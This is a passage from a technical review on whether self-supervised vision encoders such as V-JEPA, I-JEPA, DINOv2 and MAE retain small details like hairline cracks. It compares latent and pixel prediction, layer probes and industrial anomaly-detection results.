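In the same tests, V-JEPA 2 matched 7.78% of ScanNet points to within 5 pixels, and V-JEPA 2.1 matched 30.90%. The two models differ in size as well as training, so these figures support the pattern in Mur-Labadia and colleagues' ablations but don't isolate the effect of training. MAE matched only 6.64%, so poor fine matching isn't unique to models that predict embeddings.

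Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, attribute part of the problem to which patches are hidden. Random masks mostly hide flat areas, which the model can fill in from their neighbours. Their model, LingBot-Vision, uses its own predictions to find patches that contain an edge, always hides those, and has to recover the edge's geometry as well as the usual embedding-based target. With one billion parameters, it estimates depth on NYUv2 more accurately than the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. LingBot-Vision belongs to the DINO family rather than the JEPAs, but its masking rule could apply to either. Because a crack is a thin line, the rule might select it for masking, but only if the model detects it first.

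The decline with longer training also occurs outside JEPAs. Fu and colleagues note that DINOv3 needed an extra constraint to stop its patch embeddings from degrading over long training runs.

### Is the last layer always the worst place to look?

Networks trained with quite different objectives also lose local information near the output. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Object boundaries were easiest to recover from layers 5 and 6 of 12, and depth from layer 8. Both were much harder to recover from the last layer. Like I-JEPA after long training, the network stored depth in very few directions. Removing one direction raised the depth error by 165%, while removing a random one changed it by less than 1%. In *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark of spatial relations between objects, embeddings from DINOv2 and the 3D-reconstruction model VGGT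 were most useful at layers 18 and 20 of 24.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, which reconstructs pixels. The probes had to distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or a cube might turn into a cone. The clips in each pair were identical until a single break point. On V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from near chance to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle third and then declined. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar pattern, so predicting embeddings can't be the sole cause of the decline.

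In clips of a single rolling ball, Joseph and colleagues could recover the ball's speed and acceleration from the encoder's earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through onward.

The last layers work best for other tasks. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on pairs of clips that differ only minimally. A small non-linear probe judged 51.56% of pairs consistently a quarter of the way through the network and 86.31% at the last layer. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that early layers of V-JEPA 2 already separate types of camera motion, but deep layers are best for detecting anomalies.

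The two studies are harder to reconcile on IntPhys 2, a more varied test of impossible events. *What, Where, and How* found every layer close to chance. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* reports that V-JEPA 2's score rose from 16% a quarter of the way through the network to 54.24% at three-quarters. The studies used different measures, so their results may not contradict each other, but they don't support strong claims about where the model encodes information about impossible events, or whether it does at all.

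A failed probe on the last layer is therefore weak evidence that an encoder never represented a feature. To test whether it represented a hairline crack, one would also need to probe the earlier layers. Even if a probe detected the crack there, that information would be of limited use to a robot whose controller receives only the last layer's output.

### Motion, texture and background

V-JEPA's embeddings preserve motion particularly well. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) used linear probes to test whether embeddings capture if a clip is playing forwards or backwards, and how fast. The probes scored 80.8 and 81.2 on these two tasks with V-JEPA, 65.1 and 76.8 with VideoMAE, and 65.3 and 73.5 with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. V-JEPA also scored highest on direction of motion, at 98.8, but the paper notes that position in the first time step is enough to solve that task.

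Some of the motion that V-JEPA 2 preserves is subtle. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) used clips of people pretending to do something, which may differ visibly from the real action only in small details, such as whether a hand makes contact. A probe on the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder nearly matched a VideoMAE model whose weights the researchers had fully retrained for action recognition. The paper concludes that V-JEPA 2 retains fine-grained contact cues, which is good evidence that the encoder keeps more than the gist of a scene. However, the hand and the object are the main subject of these clips, and a hand that strays towards a blade may not be the main subject of its video.

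Texture, colour and background are less prominent in the embeddings of several image encoders than the class of the main object. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) compares how well encoders capture different factors in photographs. LeJEPA, which compares different views of an image rather than predicting masked regions, scored 0.865 for class, but only 0.664 for texture, 0.616 for colour and 0.594 for background. An untrained network scored 0.620 for class and between 0.53 and 0.55 for the other three, so training improved all four scores, but class by far the most. DINO, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 also scored higher for class than for the other three, so the imbalance seems to be common among encoders trained without labels. It might matter for an oil stain, which changes the colour and texture of the background.

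### Finding one object in clutter

Of these general studies, *WALDO* (2026) comes closest to testing the search for a small cue. The task is to find a particular object in a cluttered scene, given one example of it. *WALDO* first compared the example's embedding directly with those of the scene, without training anything. On 20 test objects, V-JEPA 2.1 was the weakest encoder. Its best match was correct in 21 to 23% of cases, compared with 33% for PE-Spatial, an image encoder designed for spatial tasks.

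They then trained a detection network on top of each frozen encoder, and the order reversed. The detector scored 0.290 with V-JEPA 2.1 embeddings of a short clip and 0.332 with embeddings of a single image, but only 0.210 with PE-Spatial. So V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings did contain useful information about the objects, but in a form that direct comparison could not use.

Treating the input as an image instead of a two-frame clip improved the trained detector but slightly worsened direct matching, from 0.226 to 0.207. Direct matching can therefore be misleading about which version of an encoder retains more. It also worked far worse with earlier layers than with the last layer for every encoder except PE-Spatial.

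When Assran, Bardes and colleagues used a four-layer attentive probe on V-JEPA 2 instead of a one-layer probe, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by 1.4 points for the smaller encoder and 1.0 for the larger. Those tasks mostly concern what a whole clip or picture shows. WALDO's larger reversal suggests that the choice of readout matters more when the target is one object among many. A detector for a harm cue would have the same problem, with far fewer examples to learn from.

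## Would predicting pixels keep what latent prediction drops?

Networks that predict pixels have some of the same weaknesses as JEPAs. MAE counted objects slightly better than I-JEPA, but it also did badly at matching fine points between two views. When a JEPA misses a crack, latent prediction is the cause only if a comparable model trained to predict pixels would have detected it.

Predicting pixels might keep a crack that latent prediction drops, because the image fixes the targets and the encoder can't remove the crack from them. But pixel error also gives a crack very little weight.

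### How much a crack counts in pixel error

Take a crack one pixel wide and 60 pixels long in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It covers 60 of 50,176 pixels, or about 0.12% of the image. Suppose it is darker than the metal around it by 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A model that fills in plain metal instead adds this much to the average squared error:

$$\frac{60}{50{,}176}\times 0.3^2 \approx 0.00011$$

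Getting the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.01, which nobody would notice, adds almost as much to the loss as leaving out the crack. If the crack's contrast is 0.1 instead of 0.3, leaving it out adds only a ninth as much.

Rescaling the targets can change this a lot. In one version of MAE, He and colleagues rescale each patch's pixels to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The crack crosses about four of the 196 patches. If the metal is otherwise perfectly plain, the crack accounts for nearly all the variation in those four, so its share of the total rises to about 2%. But real metal has grain and cameras add noise, and the rescaling amplifies both as well.

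Training also doesn't directly reward a masked pixel model for encoding a visible crack, because MAE, like I-JEPA, computes its loss only on hidden patches. But the visible part of a crack helps the model predict the hidden part. With three-quarters of the patches hidden at random, a crack that crosses four patches will be partly visible and partly hidden in about two-thirds of training steps. Encoding the crack lowers the loss only slightly, but this benefit can't fade over training as it can in a JEPA.

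Pendharkar's reconstruction model recovered its patch perfectly, but that patch covered 9 of 144 pixels, about 50 times the share of the image that the crack covered.

### Large patterns first

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) examines what a pixel model learns when the size of its embedding is limited. If the encoder and decoder are linear, the best embedding of $K$ numbers records the $K$ directions along which the training images vary most, which is the same solution as principal component analysis (PCA). In photographs, these directions are mostly broad patterns of light and dark.

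To test whether these patterns are useful for recognition, Balestriero and LeCun filtered the images of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the top directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom directions, which explained 20% (the two sets overlap). Most of the variance in photographs is concentrated in a few directions, so the bottom set contains far more of them, too many for a small embedding to hold. Still, the result shows that pixel variance is a poor guide to how useful a direction is for classification.

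Non-linear autoencoders also learned the top directions first and the bottom ones much more slowly. A thin, faint crack lies mostly in the bottom directions, so a pixel model would probably learn it late. Littwin and colleagues' linear MAE similarly learns features in order of their covariance, which grows with area and contrast.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the model has learned small details such as cracks. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of ImageNet, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error could have accuracies anywhere from 50% to almost 90%. Two pixel models could likewise have almost the same error even if only one encodes cracks.

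An autoencoder can avoid these problems if its embedding is large enough, and it trains for long enough, to encode both the broad patterns and the fine ones. Masking also helps. Balestriero and LeCun note that it raised MAE's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. They prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input, another common way to make reconstruction harder, has no such benefit in the linear case. But the benefit of masking depends on the dataset and the size of the masked patches. They also measure it by how well the embedding supports classification, and a mask that helps a model recognise saws may not help it encode cracks in them.

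### When size stops mattering

A crack's small size isn't necessarily a disadvantage when a model compares embeddings. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) exactly solve a linear model of reconstruction and one of joint embedding. Both models use augmentations, which are random alterations of an image such as added noise. The reconstruction model must recover the original image from an altered copy. The joint-embedding model must give two altered copies similar embeddings, while a constraint on the spread of the embeddings prevents collapse.

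Let $v$ be a feature's variance across the dataset and $a$ the variance that the augmentations add to it. If the features vary independently and the augmentations affect each one separately, the solutions reduce to a score for each feature:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v}{\sqrt{v+a}}, \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

An embedding with $k$ dimensions keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores. Multiplying $v$ and $a$ by 100 multiplies the reconstruction score by 10 but leaves the joint-embedding score unchanged. Joint embedding therefore ranks features by how well they survive the augmentations, regardless of how large the features are.

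Suppose a crack has a variance of 0.01, the augmentations add 0.001 to it, and the lighting has a variance of 4. The representation has room for only one of the two, and we want it to keep the crack. The joint-embedding model will keep the crack if the augmentations vary the lighting by at least a third of its natural standard deviation. For the reconstruction model to keep it, the augmentations would have to vary the lighting by about 21 times that standard deviation.

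Van Assel and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They divide the features into important and irrelevant ones, and ask how strongly the augmentations must randomise the irrelevant features before the model drops them all. Reconstruction needs less randomisation than joint embedding if every irrelevant feature has a variance below a certain threshold, and more if they all have variances above it. When the same important feature is the hardest to keep under both methods, the threshold is that feature's variance.

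The division into important and irrelevant features is an assumption of the model, which treats $k$ directions as important and all the others as pure noise, and defines the best embedding as one that contains only the important ones. In practice, whoever chooses the task or the augmentations decides which features are irrelevant. A crack in a saw is irrelevant if the task is to name the tool in a photograph, so a method that removes the crack has succeeded by this standard. But the same crack is the most important feature in the picture if the task is to decide whether the saw is safe to use.

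I-JEPA and V-JEPA have no augmentation chosen with cracks in mind. Their masks don't change the lighting of the visible part of a scene, but they can hide a small crack completely. If we apply the formula loosely to masks, the lighting has an $a$ close to zero and a joint-embedding score close to 1, which is higher than the crack's score. Van Assel and colleagues also prove that more unlabelled data can't correct a poor match between the augmentations and the irrelevant features. In their model, a supervised learner can overcome it with enough labelled examples.

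Their experiments with deep networks support the claim about large irrelevant features. They added pixelation, noise or blur to images from 100 ImageNet classes and trained linear probes to classify them. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, MAE lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap your own latent*. Neither DINO nor BYOL predicts masked regions, and BYOL used a different type of network, so this is only indirect evidence about JEPAs.

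### The same masks with different targets

Assran, Duval and colleagues tested the effect of I-JEPA's prediction target by changing it and keeping the rest of the training the same. With a linear probe trained on 1% of ImageNet's labels, or about 13 photographs per class, the model reached 66.9% accuracy when trained to predict embeddings and 40.7% when trained to predict pixels.

This is a large difference, but it concerns object recognition. With so few labels, a linear probe may also miss information that the pixel version encoded in a less accessible form. The score doesn't show which version encoded more fine detail, and the pixel version could have done better on cracks despite doing much worse on ImageNet.

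The gap is far smaller in a more recent experiment on video with a stronger probe. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes SALT, a method from Apple that trains in two stages. A "teacher" encoder first learns by reconstructing pixels hidden by V-JEPA's masks. The researchers then freeze it and train a second encoder, the "student", to predict the teacher's embeddings of the hidden regions, using V-JEPA's usual loss. No moving average updates the teacher, so its embeddings stay the same while the student trains.

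The table compares three encoders of 300 million parameters trained on the same 3.6 million videos. The scores are accuracies measured with an attentive probe, and the average also includes three other classification tests.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something v2 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel teacher | 75.5 | 70.4 | 66.2 | 77.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 68.4 | 79.6 |
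| SALT student | 79.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 81.9 |

The pixel teacher was only 2.3 points behind V-JEPA 2 on average and beat it on ImageNet, although it trained for a third as many steps (80,000 compared with 240,000). The student did better than both. Latent prediction therefore seems to improve classification even when the targets come from a pixel model, and it doesn't need targets that change during training.

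SALT's main advantage for preserving cracks is that its targets are fixed, so they can't grow simpler during training. If the teacher's embeddings encode cracks at the start of the student's training, they still do at the end, whereas V-JEPA's targets can lose them. Fixed targets also make the loss easier to interpret. Li and colleagues found that, across checkpoints of students trained with the same teacher, the loss predicted downstream accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.951.

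However, a frozen teacher can't supply detail it never learned. In SALT's simplest two-stage version, the best student came from a teacher trained for only 40,000 of the 240,000 total steps. If Balestriero and LeCun are right that reconstruction learns fine patterns last, stopping the teacher early could keep it from learning the detail that might justify using a pixel teacher. Like V-JEPA 2, the student also has no loss on its visible patches, so it is still less likely to retain an isolated crack.

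Li and colleagues tested classification and judgements of whether events are physically possible, but not whether the models keep small details. Their pixel teacher and their V-JEPA 2 would make a good pair for that test because they share the same data, masks and network size. The only change needed would be to train both for the same length of time.

### Keeping everything, predicting some of it

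A model could also use both objectives, with each determining part of the embedding. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) arrived at this design in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* while trying to explain why autoencoders did so badly in an artificial test.

In their test, a signal of four numbers moves in a regular, slightly noisy rotation, and four distractor numbers drift independently of it. The model receives 20 noisy mixtures of all eight numbers and compresses them into an embedding of four. A linear probe then measures how well the signal can be recovered from the embedding. As the researchers made the distractors stronger, a JEPA continued to score well, while the score of a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that also constrains the distribution of its embeddings) fell to about zero. Random, untrained projections scored higher than the autoencoder.

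This is weaker evidence against reconstruction than it looks. Reconstruction ranked the features by size, and the embedding had only four numbers, so it kept mainly the distractors and left out the signal. PCA showed that when the distractors were strong, they made up most of the first four principal components, while the next four contained the signal. A probe on components five to eight did better than one on the JEPA's embedding.

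Potapov and colleagues therefore gave an autoencoder a larger embedding and added a learned gate that selects four of its features for the predictor. The decoder reconstructs the observation from all the features, while the prediction loss applies only to the selected ones. To stop the model from lowering that loss by shrinking the features, they fixed the length of each feature's weight vector. This gated autoencoder matched or beat the JEPA at nearly every noise level. It had trouble without distractors, because the gate can select a feature that is always zero and so perfectly predictable.

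The result corrects the claim that reconstruction is inherently harmful, but it comes from a small linear system designed so that predictable features are useful. Potapov and colleagues leave non-linear models and high-dimensional data for future work.

If the design scales up, the full embedding could keep information about an unpredictable crack that the gate filters out. A hazard detector should then read the full embedding, since a planner that used only the gated part would still miss the crack.

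### Robust to noise, or blind to small marks?

The broadest comparison of finished video models favours latent prediction. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* tests V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and the pixel-trained VideoMAE-v2, all with about 300 million parameters, on deliberately damaged clips. The researchers trained the same kind of attentive probe on each frozen encoder to recognise actions.

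On kitchen videos filmed from a head-mounted camera, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 79.2% on undamaged clips and VideoMAE-v2 scored 54.0%. With half of the small blocks in each clip blanked out, the scores fell to 61.1% and 8.8%. Noise, snow, blur and similar corruptions separated the models much less. Averaged over all types and levels, V-JEPA 2.1 retained 87% of its original accuracy and VideoMAE-v2 retained 81%.

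The researchers attribute V-JEPA's robustness to its discarding of surface variation. If they are right, this could be harmful when the surface matters, since V-JEPA might discard a crack as it does snowflakes and isolated noisy pixels. But an encoder can also be robust by representing such marks separately from the action, so that the probe can ignore them. We can't tell from action-recognition accuracy which explanation is right. Corruption changed VideoMAE-v2's embeddings more, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for V-JEPA 2.1. This is consistent with the pixel model encoding more of the damage, but it doesn't show that anyone could use its embeddings to find a small mark.

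We also can't attribute all the differences to the prediction target because, as the researchers acknowledge, these public models differ in their training data, input resolution and clip length. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the target may explain only a small part. On Something-Something v2, V-JEPA 2 was 18 points ahead of VideoMAE-v2 in this comparison, but only two points ahead of a pixel model trained on the same videos with the same masks. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the 18-point gap, since the original V-JEPA scored about the same as V-JEPA 2 on this test after training on a tenth as many clips. The choice of masks may explain some of the gap. When Li and colleagues replaced V-JEPA's masks with a single random mask of the kind VideoMAE uses, their pixel teacher's average on four tests fell from 72.5 to 69.3.

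One result hints at a strength of pixel prediction. The researchers first made a difficult test using actions that differ only in the object, such as taking a plate and taking a cup. VideoMAE-v2 separated these classes better than it did easier ones, by a factor of 1.44, while the V-JEPA 2 models separated them less well, with factors of 0.84 to 0.87. Each factor compares a model with itself, so this doesn't show that VideoMAE-v2 was better overall. The researchers then replaced the test with one based on the direction of the action, on which V-JEPA did better, because they considered object identity the wrong kind of difficulty. That is reasonable for a study of how scenes change, but recognizing a crack or a spill depends on how something looks.

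Latent prediction did better than pixel prediction at recovering exact positions. In a simulated robot scene, a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's embeddings located the robot's hand to within 11.4 millimetres on average and an object to within 9.8. With VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, the errors were 18.4 and 18.3 millimetres. A linear probe trained directly on the raw pixels, which contain everything the camera recorded, had errors of 33.6 millimetres for the hand and 84.1 for the object.

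## Do these encoders register hairline cracks and other small defects?

I-JEPA's target blocks are roughly square, about 87 to 100 pixels on a side. A block can completely hide a short crack, but a longer one may extend past the block's edge, which makes it partly predictable.

How often each case occurs depends on the length of the crack. Suppose a straight crack of length $l$ lies parallel to one side of a square block of side $s$, and the block falls at random. Among the positions where the block covers at least part of the crack, the share that hide all of it is

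$$\frac{s-l}{s+l}$$

With $s = 94$ pixels, this is 81% for a crack 10 pixels long, 52% for 30 pixels and 22% for 60 pixels. Even a long crack gains less than these figures suggest, because I-JEPA hides several blocks at once and leaves only about a quarter of all patches visible, or about three in ten of the patches outside any one block.

The encoder might register short cracks even though, according to the theory so far, training does little to make it keep them. The theory treats a crack as a separate feature, but a real network may detect cracks using features it learned from other things. A crack is a thin dark line, and a network that represents cables, table edges and shadows already has to respond to thin dark lines. Research on industrial inspection is a good place to check, because many of its methods use encoders that were never trained on labelled defects.

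### What the camera leaves of a crack

An encoder can only register a crack that is still in the image after resizing. If a camera view one metre wide shrinks to 224 pixels, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm, and a crack 0.2 mm wide is about 0.04 pixels wide. If the crack is 0.3 darker than the surrounding metal on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the pixels along it darken by only about 0.013, or roughly three of the usual 256 grey levels. Camera noise can easily hide a difference that small, whatever the encoder's training objective.

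The same crack is one pixel wide if the 224 pixels span only 4.5 cm. It then fills 16 of the 256 pixels, about 6%, in a patch that it runs straight across. Covering a square metre at this scale takes about 500 close-ups.

The alternative is a larger input. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) shows maps of the model's embeddings that stay crisp for images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. At that size, the crack in the metre-wide view would be about 0.8 pixels wide, but the encoder would have to process 65,536 patches instead of 196. A crisp map of a landscape or an animal also doesn't show that the embeddings would capture a crack.

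### Masked latent prediction on factory images

No one seems to have published a test of the released I-JEPA encoder on cracks or industrial defects. The same may be true of V-JEPA and of data2vec, an earlier model that also predicts embeddings of masked regions.

Cho, Bang and Kim (2026) come closest to answering this in *Embedding Predictive Adaptation and Refinement for Multi-Modal Industrial Anomaly Detection*. They further train a DINO encoder for colour images and a second encoder for 3D scans, using a procedure like I-JEPA's. They train only on defect-free samples from MVTec 3D-AD, a collection of photographs and scans of ten kinds of product.

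The detector then stores embeddings of normal patches in a "memory bank". It scores each patch of a new product by the distance from its embedding to the nearest one in the bank. The predictor isn't used at this stage, so it doesn't matter whether it could have predicted the defect. The method works if the encoder gives a defective patch an embedding far from all those in the bank.

Cho and colleagues compared this further training with two alternatives, using the same encoders and detector. Image-level AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is chance. AUPRO measures how much of each defective region the detector finds, averaged over regions, so a small defect counts as much as a large one.

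| Further training | Image-level AUROC, % | AUPRO, % |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| Reconstruction of hidden regions | 93.6 | 97.3 |
| Prediction of hidden embeddings | 95.1 | 97.7 |
| Prediction of hidden embeddings, with variance and covariance penalties | 97.9 | 97.7 |

Predicting embeddings did at least as well as reconstruction on both measures, so there is no sign that it erased more of the defects. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the encoders already had the features from their original training, and the scores combine colour with 3D shape, which reveals dents or holes that a photograph might not show.

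In the same study, the detector reached an image-level AUROC of 80.8% with frozen encoders and no further training, and adapting the encoders raised this to 98.1%. G²SF, an earlier method, also keeps its encoders frozen but learns a better way to measure distances between patches, and it reached 97.1%. The frozen embeddings therefore probably already contained much of the information about the defects, but comparing them by plain distance didn't reveal it.

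The high AUPRO scores also depend on a generous allowance for false alarms, because they include detection thresholds that wrongly flag up to 30% of normal pixels. When Cho and colleagues lowered this limit to 1%, their complete system scored 48.6%, still the best result in their comparison. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the 30% limit allows about 15,000 false alarm pixels and the 1% limit allows about 500, which is still over eight times the area of a crack one pixel wide and 60 pixels long.

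### Checking a cabinet with a world model

A JEPA that predicts the next state did much worse at first. *Assembly-JEPA* (Hollmer and Fischer, 2026) used LeWM, the model that lost the ball in Pong, to check the assembly of electrical control cabinets. The model receives a computer-generated picture of the cabinet before an assembly step and the type of step, and predicts the embedding of the picture after the step. A large prediction error should reveal a missing or wrong part. Unmodified, LeWM had an AUROC of 50.02%, no better than guessing.

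Hollmer and Fischer then replaced the single summary embedding with patch embeddings, restricted the comparison to the region that had changed most, and added a loss that requires the change in the embeddings to identify which step took place. They also pooled the patches in that region by taking the largest value of each component, because otherwise the many unchanged patches dominated the prediction error. The AUROC rose to 88.5% on the validation cabinet and 86.9% on another cabinet held back for the final test.

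The harder test was to detect a missing part after the program had located where it belonged. Locating the region gave an AUROC of only 59.9%. The loss on the assembly step raised it to 76.1%, and pooling raised it to 81.3%. Similarly, Pendharkar's inverse-dynamics JEPA kept its patch because the model had to infer the action.

These results suggest that ordinary next-state prediction detects small changes poorly, but they don't show that LeWM's encoder missed the parts. The test measured only prediction error, which would be unreliable even with a perfect encoder, because the same type of part can go in many places and the predictor can't tell from the step alone where it will appear. Hollmer and Fischer also changed the encoder's architecture. On simple rendered scenes with more obvious changes, their model reached 99.5%. A missing component, though small in the picture, is still much larger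 than a hairline crack.

### What frozen DINO encoders detect

There is far more evidence about DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are partly masked latent predictors. DINOv2 trains with two main losses. One matches summary embeddings of different crops of the same image, as DINO does. The other comes from iBOT. One copy of the network receives the image with some patches masked, and is trained to match the output that a slowly updated copy produces for those patches from the unmasked image. This resembles I-JEPA's loss, but the target is a set of probabilities over learned categories instead of an embedding. DINOv3 is trained the same way but adds a constraint on the patch embeddings, called Gram anchoring.

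*AnomalyDINO* (2024) compares patches from a new image with patches from a few normal examples, much as a memory bank does. In the paper's test at 224 pixels, DINOv2's embeddings gave an AUROC at least four points higher than those of a transformer trained to classify ImageNet. This held on both MVTec AD, which covers 15 kinds of product and material, and VisA, which covers 12 kinds of object.

*Dinomaly* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trains a decoder to reproduce a frozen DINOv2 encoder's embeddings of normal images after a bottleneck has randomly removed part of the information. Because the training images contain no defects, the decoder tends to reproduce defects badly, and the method flags patches where its output differs from the encoder's. This depends on the encoder responding to the defect. If a cracked surface and a sound one had the same embeddings, the decoder would reproduce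 both equally well and the crack would go undetected.

Dinomaly's results are for images of 392 by 392 pixels. Real-IAD is a larger collection covering 30 kinds of product. Pixel average precision is the share of pixels marked by the detector that are really defective, averaged over thresholds.

| Dataset | Image-level AUROC, % | Pixel average precision, % |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 99.6 | 69.3 |
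| VisA | 98.7 | 53.2 |
| Real-IAD | 89.3 | 42.8 |

DINOv2 clearly encodes most of the defects in MVTec AD and VisA. Outlining a defect is harder than detecting that one is present, partly because the method scores whole patches and then interpolates between them. *FATE* (2026), which describes a different detector on frozen encoders at 448 pixels, likewise says its method is weaker at localisation.

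Dinomaly uses the encoder's middle layers, not the last ones. Its successor, described in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), uses layers 3 to 10 of 12. Pixel average precision on MVTec AD was 67.4% when the decoder had to match each of these eight layers, and 60.2% when it had to match only the last of them. This is consistent with how other vision transformers lose local detail towards the output, although the extra layers may also help simply by giving the detector more comparisons to make.

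### Does the masked loss make the difference?

DINOv2's other loss might be responsible for its success, so that success doesn't show that masked prediction alone would keep information about the same defects. Guo and colleagues compared frozen encoders, which helps to separate the effects of the two losses. The table gives the results with the original Dinomaly detector on MVTec AD at 224 pixels. CLIP is an encoder trained on images and their captions.

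| Encoder | What it learned from | Image-level AUROC, % | Pixel average precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Image labels | 97.65 | 62.58 |
| MAE | Hidden pixels | 97.25 | 63.00 |
| BEiTv2 | Hidden patches, with targets based on CLIP | 97.70 | 59.79 |
| D-iGPT | Prediction of CLIP's embeddings | 99.21 | 60.05 |
| MoCo v3 | Matching views of an image | 98.74 | 63.36 |
| DINO | Matching views of an image | 99.20 | 64.16 |
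| iBOT | Matching views and predicting hidden patches | 99.31 | 64.01 |
| DINOv2 | Matching views and predicting hidden patches | 99.26 | 62.27 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Matching views and predicting hidden patches | 99.34 | 63.04 |

The most useful comparison is between DINO and iBOT, because iBOT essentially adds a masked latent loss to DINO's view-matching loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that encoders trained with both kinds of loss consistently beat those trained with one. But iBOT's image-level AUROC is only 0.11 points higher than DINO's, and its pixel average precision is 0.15 points lower. The results were similar with 448-pixel images. Adding masked latent prediction evidently didn't make the encoder discard the defects, but it did little to preserve them either. The view-matching loss may be mainly what preserves them, and I-JEPA and V-JEPA don't have one.

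BEiTv2 and D-iGPT learn by predicting representations without matching views, so they are the closest in the table to pure latent predictors. They have the lowest pixel average precision, about three points below MAE. Latent prediction may be discarding fine detail, but the detail may also be missing from their targets, which come from CLIP. CLIP learns from captions, which rarely mention scratches, and as with SALT's frozen teacher, the student can't learn detail that its targets lack.

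MAE has the lowest image-level score but ranks fifth of nine on pixel average precision. Guo and colleagues attribute its weakness to the limited semantic content of features learned from pixels. Its patch embeddings are about as useful as the other encoders' for locating a defect, so MAE may register the damage but yield scores that are hard to compare between images.

Guo and colleagues also report a strong correlation ($R^2 = 0.91$) between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and how well it supports anomaly detection, and they suggest using that accuracy to choose an encoder. This looks like poor advice for locating small defects. Among the eight encoders in the table with a reported ImageNet score, the score explains only about 4% of the variation in pixel average precision. ImageNet accuracy could be especially misleading for I-JEPA, whose accuracy rose during training while its fine matching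 got worse.

Image size made more difference than the training objective. Guo and colleagues retested seven of the nine encoders with larger images, using 392 pixels for the two versions of DINOv2 and 448 for the others. Pixel average precision rose by between 5.7 and 7.6 points for all seven, whereas the nine encoders differed by at most 4.4 points at 224 pixels. But the image-level score, which measures how well defective products are distinguished from sound ones, fell slightly for four of the five encoders that had trained only at 224 pixels.

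Dinomaly2 shows the same pattern with a DINOv2 encoder. When the image size increased from 280 to 448 pixels, pixel average precision rose from 66.7% to 70.3%, while image-level AUROC stayed at 99.8%. Pixel average precision reached 73.0% with the large version of DINOv3 at 448 pixels. Moving from 224 to 448 pixels could therefore matter more for a barely visible crack than switching between these encoders.

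DINOv3 gave the best defect outlines in *SPG* (2026), which trains a detector on one set of products and applies it to another, but *Crane* (2025) found DINOv2 slightly better. On seven industrial datasets, DINOv2 had an AUPRO of 92.3% against 90.6% for DINOv3 when both encoders divided the image into the same number of patches. These scores measure the encoder and the detector together, so which encoder does better may depend on the detector.

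### Faint defects and real cracks

An average AUROC of over 99% can hide a failure on hairline cracks if most of the defects are easy to see. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) tested AnomalyCLIP, a detector built on CLIP, and found that its AUROC fell from 0.939 for high-contrast defects to 0.900 for medium contrast and 0.768 for low contrast. The figures may differ for DINOv2 or a JEPA. But a hairline crack narrower than a pixel would have low contrast for any encoder, because the pixel averages the crack with the surface around it.

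Performance also varies with the object. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.77 on pushpins for a memory-bank detector with DINOv3 embeddings. The same detector performed at about chance with SwinV2, a transformer trained on image labels.

Conditions outside the factory are harder still. Guo and colleagues applied Dinomaly2 to MIAD, a dataset for outdoor maintenance inspection with uncontrolled weather and lighting. Dinomaly2 achieved an image-level AUROC of 84.5%, and the next best method in their comparison scored 71.5%. An AUROC of 84.5% means that if one damaged and one undamaged scene are picked at random, the undamaged one gets the higher anomaly score roughly one time in six.

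*Self-Supervised Multi-Scale Transformer with Attention-Guided Fusion for Efficient Crack Detection* (2025) uses ten public datasets, including Crack500, which has both hairline and wide cracks in asphalt, and CFD, which has thin cracks among shadows and oil stains. These photographs would be a more demanding test for a JEPA encoder than most factory defects, because asphalt's rough texture can resemble a fine crack.

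A simple linear probe on V-JEPA 2 would probably do badly at detecting hairline cracks and other small defects, because Mur-Labadia and colleagues found it hard to extract local information from that encoder. V-JEPA 2.1 should do better. Researchers who work on cracks don't always leave the encoder frozen. The review *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025) describes a recent method that adapts SAM, a general segmentation model, to new kinds of crack images by training only a small number of parameters. This shows that adaptation is practical, but not how much the frozen encoder had missed.

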